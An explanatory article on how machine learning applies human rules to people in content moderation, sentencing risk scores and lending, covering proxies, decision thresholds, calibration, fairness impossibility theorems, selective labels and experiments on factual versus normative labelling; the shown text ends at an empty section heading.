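# Machine learning as a judge of people: content moderation, sentencing recommendations and loan decisions

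## How a machine comes to apply human rules to people

In machine learning, a program derives a decision procedure from examples, whereas older software followed steps written by a programmer. Social media companies use machine learning to find and remove posts that break their rules. Some courts give judges computer-generated estimates of how likely a defendant is to offend again, and lenders use similar estimates to decide who gets a loan and at what price. In each setting, software applies rules made by people to other people, or advises the person who does.

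In a 2025 content moderation case, a Facebook user in Ecuador replied to a friend under a photo of a singer's band, "expressing my affections to you too my cholo". "Cholo" is an old insult for poorer indigenous and mestizo people, and many Ecuadorians now use it fondly. Meta, which owns Facebook, removed the comment as hateful conduct. The user appealed to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Meta restored the comment and admitted that removing it was a mistake after the Board raised the case, according to the Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026).

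The other two cases are invented. A 23-year-old man has been found guilty of burglary, his second conviction, and a judge must choose between prison and probation. The case file includes a score for how likely the police are to arrest him again within two years. A bus driver asks an online lender for $8,000 to pay off two credit cards. Software compares her income, debts and payment history with those of earlier borrowers, and she gets an offer or a refusal within a minute.

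### Norms, facts and errors

A norm is a rule or standard for what people may do, what they deserve or what a case requires. Examples are Meta's ban on slurs, the sentencing range for burglary in a criminal code and a lender's credit policy. A factual feature is a fact the norm depends on, such as whether a comment contains the word "cholo", a burglar has an earlier conviction or a loan applicant missed a payment in March. A normative judgment is a decision about whether somebody violated the norm or what the norm requires in a particular case.

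In experiments reported in *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), people who judged directly whether a rule had been broken found fewer violations than if-then logic produced from the facts. In that approach, engineers train a model to detect the forbidden feature and count every instance as a violation (if dehumanizing speech, then violation). Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, who ran the experiments, also point out that the facts are often open to dispute, which is why courts have procedures such as the unanimous jury to settle them.

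The rule itself can also be flawed, so a machine that applies it perfectly can still make the wrong decision. In 2021 a supporter of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny called another Facebook user a "common and cowardly bot". The target reported the comment, and Facebook removed it under its bullying rule. Meta's *Case on a comment related to the January 2021 protests in Russia* explains that the rule sometimes requires a report from the target. The Oversight Board agreed that the removal followed the rule but overturned the decision because the rule restricted speech more than necessary.

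Developers train a model to predict a quantity called the target variable. Often they can't measure what they care about, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists goals and their proxies for eight systems. The developers of the court tool COMPAS wanted to predict pretrial risk and used rearrest within two years or failure to appear in court as the proxy. The lender Upstart wanted to predict creditworthiness and used repayment or future salary.

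Most systems produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the system acts. Suppose a comment scores 0.6 because 12 of the 20 people who looked at it called it a violation. A platform with a threshold of 0.5 would remove the comment, while one with a threshold of 0.7 would leave it up.

A false positive is acting against someone wrongly, as Meta did in Ecuador, and a false negative is failing to act when one should have. These terms can be confusing in lending, where "positive" means a predicted default, so a false positive is a refused applicant who would have repaid. Lowering a model's threshold generally produces fewer false negatives and more false positives, and deciding how many more of one to accept for fewer of the other is itself a normative judgment.

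### Three ways to build the system

One method is to predict an outcome. Developers collect past cases with known outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid or whether the police arrested someone again. They fit a model that links the facts known at the time to the later outcome, then use it to score new cases. Wang and colleagues call this "predictive optimization" when the prediction concerns a person's future and is used to make a decision about that person. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes two advantages of the method. A fact counts only so far as it helps to predict the target, and people can see and dispute the choice of target. Rules that committees write by hand often fail to serve their stated purpose. The weakness of prediction is that a single target has to represent every goal. A judge may care about punishment, mercy, the victim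 and the defendant's chances of keeping a job, and a rearrest score covers none of these. Wang and colleagues would treat any such system as illegitimate until its developer shows how it avoids this and six other flaws.

One method is to train a model to imitate past decisions, using posts that moderators removed or left up, or case files with the sentences that judges handed down. Training adjusts the model until its output matches theirs. Where past decisions are scarce or messy, companies pay people to produce new ones. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the standard pipeline in moderation, in which experts write guidelines, annotators label content according to them, and the model trains on the labels. The method evens out the whims of individual moderators but copies any faults they share. A model can also match human decisions for bad reasons.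 The textbook chapter gives the example of a program that predicts teachers' essay grades fairly well from sophisticated vocabulary, without checking whether the essay makes sense. When the rule changes, the old labels still reflect the old rule, and relabeling them is often impractical.

**Supply the written rule.** Programmers have long translated rules into code, with brittle results. The textbook chapter tells of an assessment for state-provided care with a field for foot problems, where the assessor entered none because the person was an amputee. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that can follow instructions in ordinary language, removes the need for translation into code. The operator puts an instruction, the policy and the content into one input, the prompt. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) writes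 the task as estimating

$$P(y = 1 \mid q), \qquad q = (\text{instruction}, \text{policy}, \text{content}),$$

where $y = 1$ means that the content violates the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two models made for this kind of work, to which a developer can supply any policy.

The operator can change the rule by editing a sentence, but the model's decisions may not change as intended. Palla and colleagues cite evidence that using bullet points instead of paragraphs, or different capitalization, can alter a model's output. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) add in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that the platform's policy is only one layer in a stack of instructions, and that those of the company that built the model take priority. Testing whether a model applies a policy as intended usually means comparing its decisions with human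 ones, so this method still needs the human verdicts it was supposed to make unnecessary. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* also concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than OpenAI's models reasoning from the policy.

### The Ecuadorian comment in each system

What follows is an illustration worked out from the three designs; these are not test results.

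A moderation model could be trained to predict whether a comment will drive people out of a conversation. Perspective API, a scoring tool from Google's Jigsaw team, defines toxicity in much this way, as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment "likely to make people leave a discussion" (quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute). The service closes after December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Nobody is likely to leave over a friendly greeting that uses the word "cholo", so a model that predicts departures well would give it a low score and the comment would stay up. The model would also leave up a contemptuous "cholo" in a group where everyone enjoys the contempt. Actual tools may do worse on the friendly use. Discourse, which makes forum software, warns administrators that friendly insults easily cross the threshold of Perspective's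 standard model.

A model trained on Meta's past removals will also remove this comment if moderators mostly removed comments containing the word, as they did here. Its training data may even include this removal, labeled as correct before Meta called it an error. The Oversight Board sees a continuing problem with how Meta enforces the exception for self-referential and positive uses of slurs, and a model trained to imitate Meta's decisions would repeat those mistakes.

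A language model with the policy in its prompt could remove the comment or leave it up. Under the policy, Meta removes content that "describes or negatively targets people with slurs", but the stated rationale allows slurs that people use self-referentially or in an empowering way, if the intent is clear. A greeting to a friend is not self-reference, and it is hard to call it empowerment. Meta restored the comment on the looser ground that Ecuadorians often use the word endearingly and the context was positive. A model that applies the exception literally would remove the comment, but the same model would probably leave it up if the prompt included one more sentence about affectionate use in Ecuador.

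These systems disagree on the kind of case that people appeal, even though none of them has malfunctioned. Their designers built them for different tasks, such as predicting a reaction, reproducing a moderator's decisions, or matching one text to another.

### What anyone can check afterwards

| | Moderation | Sentencing | Lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | Content policy, such as a ban on slurs | The sentence that the law allows and the offence deserves | Lend to people who will repay, within the law |
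| Who sets it | The platform | Legislature, sentencing bodies, judges | The lender, under legislation |
| Usual target variable | A moderator's or annotator's decision | Rearrest within a fixed period | Default |
| Who suffers from a false positive | The author, who loses the post and may get a strike | The defendant, who gets a harsher sentence than warranted | The applicant, who would have repaid |
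| Who suffers from a false negative | The people whom the post attacks | Victims of a later crime | The lender, and a borrower with a debt beyond her means |
| Does the true answer become known? | No, there are only further judgments | In part: police records show rearrest, a proxy for reoffending | Yes, for loans that the lender made |

The bottom row matters most for what can be measured about these systems. There is plenty to dispute about who ought to get credit, but if the bus driver gets her loan, the lender can check its prediction, because it will eventually know whether she repaid. If the lender refuses her, nobody finds out whether she would have.

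The burglar's rearrest is also a fact, but it depends on the police as well as on him. Many crimes never come to light, and officers are selective about whom they arrest for the ones that do, as the textbook chapter notes. A court's decision can also affect the outcome. Wang and colleagues cite research in which higher bail made reoffending more likely. Even if a court knew every crime the man went on to commit, it would not know whether he deserved two years in prison for the burglary.

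No later event can show whether a comment broke a rule. A violation exists only as somebody's judgment, which can change while the words stay the same. The Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* describes a Facebook comment from early 2025 that dismissed a politician's message as meant for "tugeges". Meta had added the word to its list of slurs in January 2024 as an ethnic insult against the Kikuyu. Its software removed the comment, and a human moderator upheld the removal on appeal. In July 2025, after questions from the Board, Meta took the word off the list and restored the comment. The Board then held that the word should not have qualified as a slur when the user posted the comment, and arguably not in early 2024 either. The comment would therefore count as a violation in training data from spring 2025 but not in data from that autumn. A moderation model's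 accuracy figure measures how often its output matches the judgments of particular people at a particular time.

### Two meanings of calibration

People use "calibration" for two different properties of these systems. In the statistical sense a score is calibrated if, of all cases scored at 70 percent, about 70 percent turn out positive, and likewise for every other score. With $S$ for the score and $Y$ for the target variable (1 if the outcome occurs, 0 if it does not):

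$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = s) = s \quad \text{for every } s.$$

Castro's *Just Machines* describes the property that matters in debates on fairness as similar predictions having similar meanings across groups defined by protected attributes. A score can lose this property when it is used in a new place. The Public Safety Assessment, an American pretrial tool, is based on data from about 300 jurisdictions, and Wang and colleagues report that some courts using it have less than a tenth of the violent reoffending found in those data. Its risk thresholds lead those courts to detain too many people.

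The University of Toronto's *New research on training decision-making AI reveals insights into normative judgments* uses "calibration of machine behaviour to human norms" in the other sense, which is more plainly called agreement with human judgment. This is how often a system makes the decision that a stated group of people, following a stated procedure, would make. Any claim of agreement has to specify both the group and the procedure. On "tugeges", for example, Meta's software agreed with Meta's moderator but disagreed with the Board.

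A risk score can be perfectly calibrated and still be a poor guide to the sentences judges would give. In a hypothetical group of 200 convicted defendants, 100 are young shoplifters, of whom 70 will be rearrested within two years. The other 100 are older people who each committed one grave assault, of whom 10 will be rearrested. A tool that scores every shoplifter at 0.7 and every assailant at 0.1 is therefore perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 0.5, it recommends prison for all the shoplifters and probation for all the assailants. A panel of judges who sentence by the gravity of the offence might instead imprison 90 of the assailants and 10 of the shoplifters. The tool and the panel would then agree on only 20 of the 200 cases. More data on rearrest would not help, because the tool already predicts rearrest as well as its two groups allow, and the judges were not sentencing by risk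 of rearrest.

In moderation the two senses are closer, because the target variable is usually already a human judgment. A calibrated score of 0.7 means that about 70 percent of posts with that score get a "yes" from the labellers, but this holds only for those labellers and the question they answered. If the question was whether a comment contains obscene language, the score can be exactly right about that and still lead a platform to remove comments that the same people would have allowed if they had been shown the rule.

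## What theory says about error costs, fairness measures and missing outcomes

Somebody has to set a threshold to turn a score into a decision. If a moderation score accurately gives the probability that a comment breaks the platform's rule, the platform can use decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, to work out how high that probability should be before it removes the comment.

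### From the costs of errors to a threshold

Let $r$ be the probability of a violation, $C_{FP}$ the cost of a false positive (removing a permitted comment) and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a false negative (leaving up a violation). If the platform removes the comment, it makes a mistake with probability $1-r$, so the expected cost is $(1-r)\,C_{FP}$. If it leaves the comment up, the expected cost is $r\,C_{FN}$. Removal is cheaper when $r\,C_{FN} > (1-r)\,C_{FP}$, which rearranges to

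$$r > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}.$$

If a wrongful removal and a missed violation are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a wrongful removal is three times as bad, the threshold is 3/(3+1), or 0.75. A comment with a score of 0.6 comes down at the first threshold and stays up at the second.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the general version of this threshold and showed that a single number, in effect the ratio of the two costs, determines it for every yes-or-no decision of this kind. The costs can be money, wasted time or the severity of an illness. Elkan also notes that standard learning algorithms, which aim for the fewest mistakes, implicitly use a threshold of 0.5. An engineer who uses one without considering costs therefore treats the two errors as equally bad.

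The short formula assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, drop that assumption for pretrial detention, where jailing someone is costly even if he would have committed a crime. Their threshold is the cost of detaining a person divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detention, a court should detain defendants with at least a 50 percent chance of offending. A threshold of 25 percent means society is willing to detain four people to prevent one more violent crime.

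No dataset contains that cost ratio. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that, in predicting reoffending, a false negative costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false positive. The formula converts these estimates into thresholds of about 28 percent and 6 percent, so a defendant with a 15 percent risk counts as low-risk under the first and high-risk under the second. More rearrest data might change the 15 percent to 14 or 17, but the court would still need to make a normative judgment about how to weigh the harm to a person wrongly held against the harm to a victim. Every threshold implies such a judgment, even if nobody made it deliberately. For example, a platform that removes only comments scored above 0.9 behaves as if a wrongful removal were nine times as bad as a missed violation.

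A single threshold also requires a given kind of error to be equally bad in every case, and often it isn't. For example, wrongly removing a video of a police shooting is a worse mistake than wrongly removing a joke.

### Equal errors and equal meaning

Applying the same threshold to everyone can produce very different error rates in different groups. In 2016, ProPublica journalists and Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, disagreed over whether such differences made the tool racially biased. Later theorems showed that the two sides' standards of fairness generally cannot both be met.

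Chouldechova works with four quantities, calculated separately for each group. The base rate $p$ is the share of the group with a later rearrest. The positive predictive value, $PPV$, is the share of people flagged as high-risk who have a later rearrest. The false positive rate, $FPR$, is the share of people without a rearrest whom the tool flags anyway. The false negative rate, $FNR$, is the share of people with a rearrest whom the tool fails to flag. One equation ties them together:

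$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\cdot(1-FNR).$$

The equation is only a way of counting. Suppose a tool has a $PPV$ of 0.6 and an $FNR$ of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| People with a later rearrest | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged (60 percent) | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged, so that 60 percent of flags are right | 200 | 120 |
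| People without a rearrest | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 0.40 | 120/700 ≈ 0.17 |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool catches the same share of future arrestees in each, but a person in group A who is not later arrested is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in group B. In the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, Chouldechova found rearrest rates of 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, so any flag that was equally reliable for both groups had to produce some imbalance in error rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulated 20,000 people with base rates of 50 and 30 percent and found that the gap did not close at any threshold.

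A designer could require equal error rates instead. With an $FPR$ of 0.40 in group B as well, the tool would wrongly flag 280 people there, and only 180 of its 460 flags, or 39 percent, would be correct. A judge who read "high risk" in a file would then need to know the defendant's group to judge how likely the label was to be correct.

(Definitions vary, which causes confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes the false positive rate as the share of flagged people who got the flag wrongly. That is $1-PPV$, a different quantity, and it is 0.4 in both columns of the table.)

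Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. Their three conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that people who are later rearrested have the same average score in both groups, and that people who are not rearrested also have the same average score in both groups. No scoring method can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

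The proof is short enough to do with the two groups in the table. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to its number of rearrests, since ten people with a score of 0.7 add 7 to the total and account for about seven rearrests. Let $x$ be the average score of people without a rearrest and $y$ the average score of people with one. If both groups share the same $x$ and $y$, then

$$500x + 500y = 500 \quad\text{and}\quad 700x + 300y = 300.$$

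The only solution is $x=0$ and $y=1$, which describes a tool that never makes a mistake. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions.

The theorem applies to scores from any source, including a judge's hunches as well as software. It assumes a yes-or-no outcome and takes the base rates as given, however the police or anyone else produced them. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend which condition to give up.

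### Replies to the theorems

Some critics say equal error rates were never the right goal. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a group's false positive rate depends on who is in the group as well as on how the tool treats them. Suppose 500 people in group A have no later rearrest, and the tool rated 200 of them high-risk, a false positive rate of 40 percent. The police then start arresting more people in the group for minor drug offences. This adds 300 people whom the tool rates low-risk and who have no later rearrest. The false positive rate falls to 25 percent (200/800), even though the tool treats everyone else as before and the group is arguably worse off.

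Equalizing the rates can also mean treating people with the same risk differently. Corbett-Davies and Goel start from a single detention threshold of 25 percent and estimate that equal false positive rates in Broward County would require thresholds of 31 percent for black defendants and 17 percent for white defendants. (They print the two figures the other way round, but they argue that white defendants would face the stricter threshold, which is only true in this order.) Under these thresholds, a white defendant with a 20 percent risk would be detained, while a black defendant with a 30 percent risk would be released.

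*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) traces the appeal of equal false positive rates to a hypothetical case in which a court already knows who would not be rearrested and has to detain some of them by lottery. Equal odds of detention would then be fair. Real courts don't know who would be rearrested, so they have to use the evidence about each person to weigh the error of detaining someone who would not be rearrested against the error of releasing someone who would.

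According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Brian Hedden holds that calibration within groups is the only proposed statistical measure that fairness requires. But calibration alone is a weak safeguard. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to avoid black customers and scores people only by zip code. Suppose half the applicants in a mostly black neighborhood have a 5 percent risk of default and half have a 35 percent risk. The bank gives all of them a score of 20 percent, which is perfectly calibrated, and refuses everyone above 15 percent. The applicants with a 5 percent risk are denied loans because the bank chose to ignore their incomes.

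The encyclopedia also covers philosophers who still see some value in comparing errors. Deborah Hellman argues that a different ratio of false positives to false negatives in two groups is a reason to suspect unfairness but does not establish it, because base rates also affect the ratio. Others stress the consequences of a high score, because extra false positives are a serious complaint if the result is prison and much less of one if the result is an offer of help. The case against requiring equal false positive rates looks strong, but it is weaker against treating a gap in those rates as a warning sign, since a large gap is a reason to check the threshold and the data.

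Another reply is to keep the measures but require only approximate equality. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and Drushchak, 2023) shows that a large set of models can satisfy all the criteria if they are relaxed slightly. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come very close to meeting all their conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The two results are compatible because whoever sets the tolerance decides what counts as close.

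Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out how much unfairness there is to distribute. For any score that is calibrated over the whole population,

$$\text{imbalance} + \text{miscalibration} = MSE \times \big(P(G{=}1 \mid Y{=}1) - P(G{=}1 \mid Y{=}0)\big).$$

Imbalance is the gap between groups in the average score of people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is the gap in outcomes between people with the same score. Both are weighted by the number of people they affect. $MSE$, the mean squared error, is the average squared difference between score and outcome. The bracket is the difference between group A's share of the people with a rearrest (500 of 800 in the table) and its share of the people without one (500 of 1,200), which is 0.208.

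Two crude scoring rules illustrate the identity. The first gives everyone in group A 0.5 and everyone in group B 0.3. It is calibrated in both groups, its $MSE$ is 0.23, and the total of 0.048 is all imbalance. The second ignores the group and gives everyone 0.4. It has no imbalance, but its $MSE$ is 0.24 and the total of 0.050 is all miscalibration. A more accurate score would shrink the total, which is why Elzayn and Goldin describe accuracy and fairness as complements. They add that gaps in opposite directions cancel out in the sum, so a small total can hide large gaps. They also show that the conflict need not arise in the same way when the outcome is a quantity rather than a yes or no.

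Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a weaker form of calibration, called Spanning, that is compatible with equal error rates. The results in *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) are less encouraging. The paper extends the analysis to every finite checklist of criteria. It also proves that when base rates differ, removing all trace of group membership from the data, both overall and among people with the same outcome, removes everything that helps to predict the outcome.

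Another option is to change the decision and keep the score calibrated. This works because, as Chouldechova points out, calibration does not guarantee an equal $PPV$. If every flagged person scores 0.6 in one group and 0.9 in another, the score can be calibrated in both groups even though flags are correct 60% of the time in the first and 90% in the second. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) relies on this to combine calibrated scores with decisions that have equal error rates. In its application to COMPAS, the method randomly moves some people to new scores, so two defendants with identical records can get different scores, which may be hard to justify to the one with the worse score.

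The theorems also treat base rates as fixed, although people may change their behavior when the rule changes. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models this response and shows that equal error rates and equal predictive value can then both hold, even for groups in quite different circumstances. The proof establishes that rules achieving both exist in the model, but real defendants may not know enough about a risk tool to respond to it in this way.

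### Outcomes that nobody sees

All of these measures require knowing everyone's outcome, which lenders and courts usually don't know. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. The lender approves 800 of them, and 40 default, so the default rate among borrowers is 5 percent. Nobody knows how many of the other 200 would have defaulted. If the lender had approved everyone, the default rate could have been anywhere from 4 percent (40 defaults, if none of the 200 defaulted) to 24 percent (240 defaults, if all of them did). Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because earlier decisions select whose outcomes appear in the data.

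The lender's error rates are just as uncertain, because it cannot tell from its own records whether any refused applicant would have repaid. Of the applicants it accepted, 760 repaid. If all 200 refused applicants would have repaid too, the lender wrongly refused 200 of 960 good customers, a false positive rate of 21 percent. If none would have, the rate is zero.

Real lending data can leave much more uncertainty. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 records from LendingClub, an American online lender, covering 337,277 rejected applications and 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 defaulted. By the same arithmetic, the default rate across all applications could be anywhere from about 2 to 89 percent. Neither extreme is believable, but ruling them out requires an assumption about the applicants who were rejected.

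The usual assumption is that refused applicants would have defaulted as often as approved applicants with the same recorded facts. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that this fails if some kinds of applicant had no chance of approval, or if the lender relied on unrecorded "soft information", such as an impression from an interview. Suppose the records suggest that 10 percent of the 200 refused applicants would have defaulted, which makes the overall rate 6 percent. If the loan officer had noticed trouble in the interviews and the true figure was 40 percent, the overall rate would be 12 percent, but the records would be the same.

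Comparing lenient and strict officials can narrow the range with fewer assumptions. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) attributes this approach to Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017). A more lenient officer might approve 900 of 1,000 similar applicants and see 60 defaults. Because the outcomes for the other 100 are unknown, the default rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 6 to 16 percent. The same range applies to the stricter officer's applicants if applicants were assigned to officers at random.

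Missing outcomes affect fairness tests too. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests on approved borrowers misstated the accuracy and fairness of lending models for all applicants. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that a comparison among accepted people misses any disparity among the rejected. A lender can fill the gaps with predicted outcomes, but then the fairness test depends on the quality of the model that made the predictions. Platforms have a similar problem if human reviewers see only the posts that software flags. They can count the flags that reviewers reject but not the violations that the software missed.

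### A perfect prediction of the wrong thing

If every outcome were visible and the model predicted all of them correctly, the fairness measures would not conflict. Perfect prediction is one of the two cases in which this happens. The decisions could still be wrong if the target variable were a proxy.

In a hypothetical example, two neighborhoods each have 500 released defendants, and 100 in each neighborhood commit another crime. The police patrol the first neighborhood more heavily and arrest 60 of its reoffenders, but only 30 in the second. A model that predicts rearrest perfectly flags those 60 and 30 people. It misses 40 percent of the reoffenders in the first neighborhood and 70 percent in the second, but an auditor who has only the arrest records would find no false positives or false negatives and would find the model calibrated in both places.

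Any model that always predicts the proxy correctly will differ from the right judgment in exactly the cases where the proxy does. More data and better algorithms can improve the model's predictions of the proxy without making the proxy a better measure of the right judgment. The cost formula has the same problem when a court multiplies the harm of a future crime by the probability of an arrest, because a crime and an arrest are different events.

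Sometimes a better proxy is available. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that black and white Americans who commit the same offence often face different chances of arrest, especially for minor crimes such as drug use. They add that researchers believe arrests for violence are less distorted. Predicting only violent arrests may therefore reduce the error, but it ignores other crimes.

Better measurement cannot help when what is missing is not something that can be measured, such as what the burglar deserves. Similarly, the lender may correctly predict that the bus driver will repay her $8,000 loan, but she may do it by falling behind on her rent. Whether the loan was a good decision depends partly on how much her hardship should count, which cannot be determined from repayment data.

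In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) doubts that an algorithm's statistical properties reveal much about what happens to people, and wants to study the institutions that use it. The mathematics is still useful for the narrower job of ruling out impossible promises. For example, if groups have different base rates and predictions are imperfect, no calibrated risk score can produce flags that have equal error rates across groups and are also equally reliable in each group. Mathematics cannot establish whether a platform's users think a wrongful removal is three times as bad as a missed slur, or whether the public would want a court to give up equal error rates for a score that means the same thing for everyone. Finding out requires asking them, and the answers may depend on how the question is put.

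## Experiments on how people label facts and rule violations

Balagopalan and colleagues invented four codes to compare people's direct judgments of violations with if-then logic. They based the codes on real dress codes, school meal policies, pet policies and forum guidelines. Each code lists three features, and anything with at least one of them violates the code.

| Code | Features that count as a violation | Extra violations when people judged only the facts |
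|---|---|---|
| Clothing | High skin exposure; text or images on the clothes; short shorts or skirt | Under 8 percentage points |
| Meal | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Pet | Large dog; poorly groomed; looks aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
| Comment | Negative remarks about race, religion, gender or similar traits; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

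For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 photos or comments and recruited labellers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In the descriptive condition, 20 people per object answered yes or no to three questions, such as whether a meal was high in sugar, without seeing the rule. The researchers then applied the rule themselves, counting any "yes" as a violation, to produce a "descriptive label". In the normative condition, another 20 people read the rule, decided whether the object broke it (the "normative label"), and then ticked the features that justified their answer.

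Suppose 14 of 20 people tick at least one feature for a plate of pancakes, but only 10 of the 20 who read the meal policy call the plate a violation. The plate's descriptive label is 0.7 and its normative label is 0.5. If people applied rules as if-then statements, the two numbers would match, apart from differences due to chance.

### How large the gap is

Balagopalan and colleagues also report the average gap regardless of direction, which was about 10 points for clothing and comments and 20 for meals and pets. The excess of violations shown in the table is better evidence, because two groups of 20 rarely agree exactly. If the public is evenly split on an object, two random groups of 20 will differ by 12 or 13 points on average even when both answer the same question.

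The researchers also tested each object separately. The two conditions gave significantly different results for 37.8 percent of the meals but only 3.5 percent of the comments. A test at the usual 5 percent level can flag up to 5 percent of objects when there is no real difference, so chance alone could produce the figure for comments. The evidence for comments, the setting closest to content moderation, is therefore a small shift in the average. But the test also misses many real differences, because with 20 people in each condition, the counts for an object that divides people evenly must differ by about seven to be significant.

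Most of the significant differences were in contentious cases. Balagopalan and colleagues called an object contentious if at least 20 percent of its descriptive labels disagreed with the rest. Results differed significantly for 63 percent of the contentious meals. Comments were an exception, as significant differences were more common among uncontentious comments (4.9 percent) than among comments overall.

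The if-then rule could have inflated the descriptive figures by itself, because three questions give a careless labeller three chances to tick a box by mistake. This can't be the whole explanation, since people who had read the rule also ticked 11 of the 12 individual features less often. Some of them may just have been keeping their answers consistent, since a person who has called a plate of pancakes acceptable may hesitate to describe it as high in sugar.

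### Context, wording and order

Another possible explanation is that people who read the rule had more context. What counts as "high skin exposure" differs between an office and a night out. The researchers therefore added a descriptive-with-context condition, with the same factual questions plus a sentence about the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. The results still differed significantly from the normative labels under all four codes. The extra sentence did not significantly change the factual answers for meals and pets. For comments, the share with significantly different results rose from about 4 to 10 percent, so the context seems to have made the mismatch worse.

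The researchers also reworded the normative question to ask about compliance instead of violation, in case people disliked making an accusation. This made no significant difference. Asking about the features before the verdict also made no significant difference, which suggests that knowing the rule matters more than the order of the questions. Both checks used a subsample of the objects, so they could have missed small effects. The gap also remained after the researchers controlled for the labellers' demographics.

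### Do people give the benefit of the doubt?

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people treat a factual mistake, such as being wrong about the sugar in a meal, differently from wrongly finding a violation, which may harm another person. Under the cost formula, a person who thinks a false positive is the worse error needs to be surer before saying "violation".

A little extra caution would be enough to produce the gap. Suppose people's confidence that a meal breaks the policy ranges evenly from 0 to 100 percent. If everyone who is more than 50 percent sure says yes, half say yes. If they consider a wrongful finding twice as bad as a missed violation, the threshold rises to 67 percent and a third say yes. The difference is 17 points, about what the researchers found for meals.

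The differences between the codes are harder to explain this way. People applying the dress code or the comment guidelines are judging a person, yet these codes produced the smaller gaps. Rejecting a lunch hardly hurts anybody, although rejecting a dog may matter a lot to its owner. Meals and pets may have left more room for doubt, since people can't tell from a photo exactly how much sugar is in a bowl of cereal. The experiment can't settle this because it didn't vary the consequences of a violation.

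*Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (Simon and Mahan, 1971) provides some evidence on how jurors weigh consequences. In the study, 69 people on jury duty and 88 students listened to a recorded homicide trial, deliberated in small groups, and then said how probable a claim must be before a court decides against the defendant. For civil cases, where the standard is "by a preponderance of the evidence", judges in an earlier survey gave a median of 5.4 out of 10. The jurors' median was 7.5. By the cost formula, the judges treated the two errors as roughly equal, while the jurors treated a wrongful finding as three times as bad as a missed one.

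The jurors also wanted more certainty for serious crimes, with a median of 9.5 for murder and 7.5 for petty larceny, although the legal standard is the same for both. This fits the idea that people are more careful when the accused has more to lose, but the jurors were only saying what they would require. On average, they said they needed a probability of 7.9 to convict, but those who gave an estimate and then voted guilty had estimated the probability of guilt at only 6.8.

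Simon and Mahan also found an effect of question order that they had not predicted. Half the participants gave a verdict first, and half first estimated the probability that the defendant had committed the act. When the estimate came first, guilty votes before deliberation fell from 51 to 38 percent among jurors and from 20 to 9 percent among students. The groups had only 32 to 44 people each, and neither drop is statistically significant by ordinary standards.

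If the effect is real, thinking about the facts first made jurors more lenient, while the factual questions in the labelling experiment led to more findings of violation. Both results can hold because the jurors gave the verdict themselves, whereas in the descriptive condition a formula turned the factual answers into a verdict, and nobody could reconsider it.

People may also consider a rule's purpose when judging whether someone broke it. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, gave 115 people stories about simple rules, such as a restaurant's ban on dogs, meant to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers. In one story, a blind man brings a well-trained guide dog, which breaks the wording of the rule but not its purpose. In another, a customer brings a naughty pet monkey, which does the reverse. Both wording and purpose affected whether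 people thought someone had broken the rule.

A strict if-then reading of the rule would count the guide dog as a violation and miss the monkey. Attention to a rule's purpose could also explain part of the gap in the labelling experiment, without any concern about harm. For example, a large dog that looks placid may not seem like the kind of animal a pet code is meant to keep out. Concern about harm and attention to purpose probably both play a part, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

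### What a model learns from each kind of label

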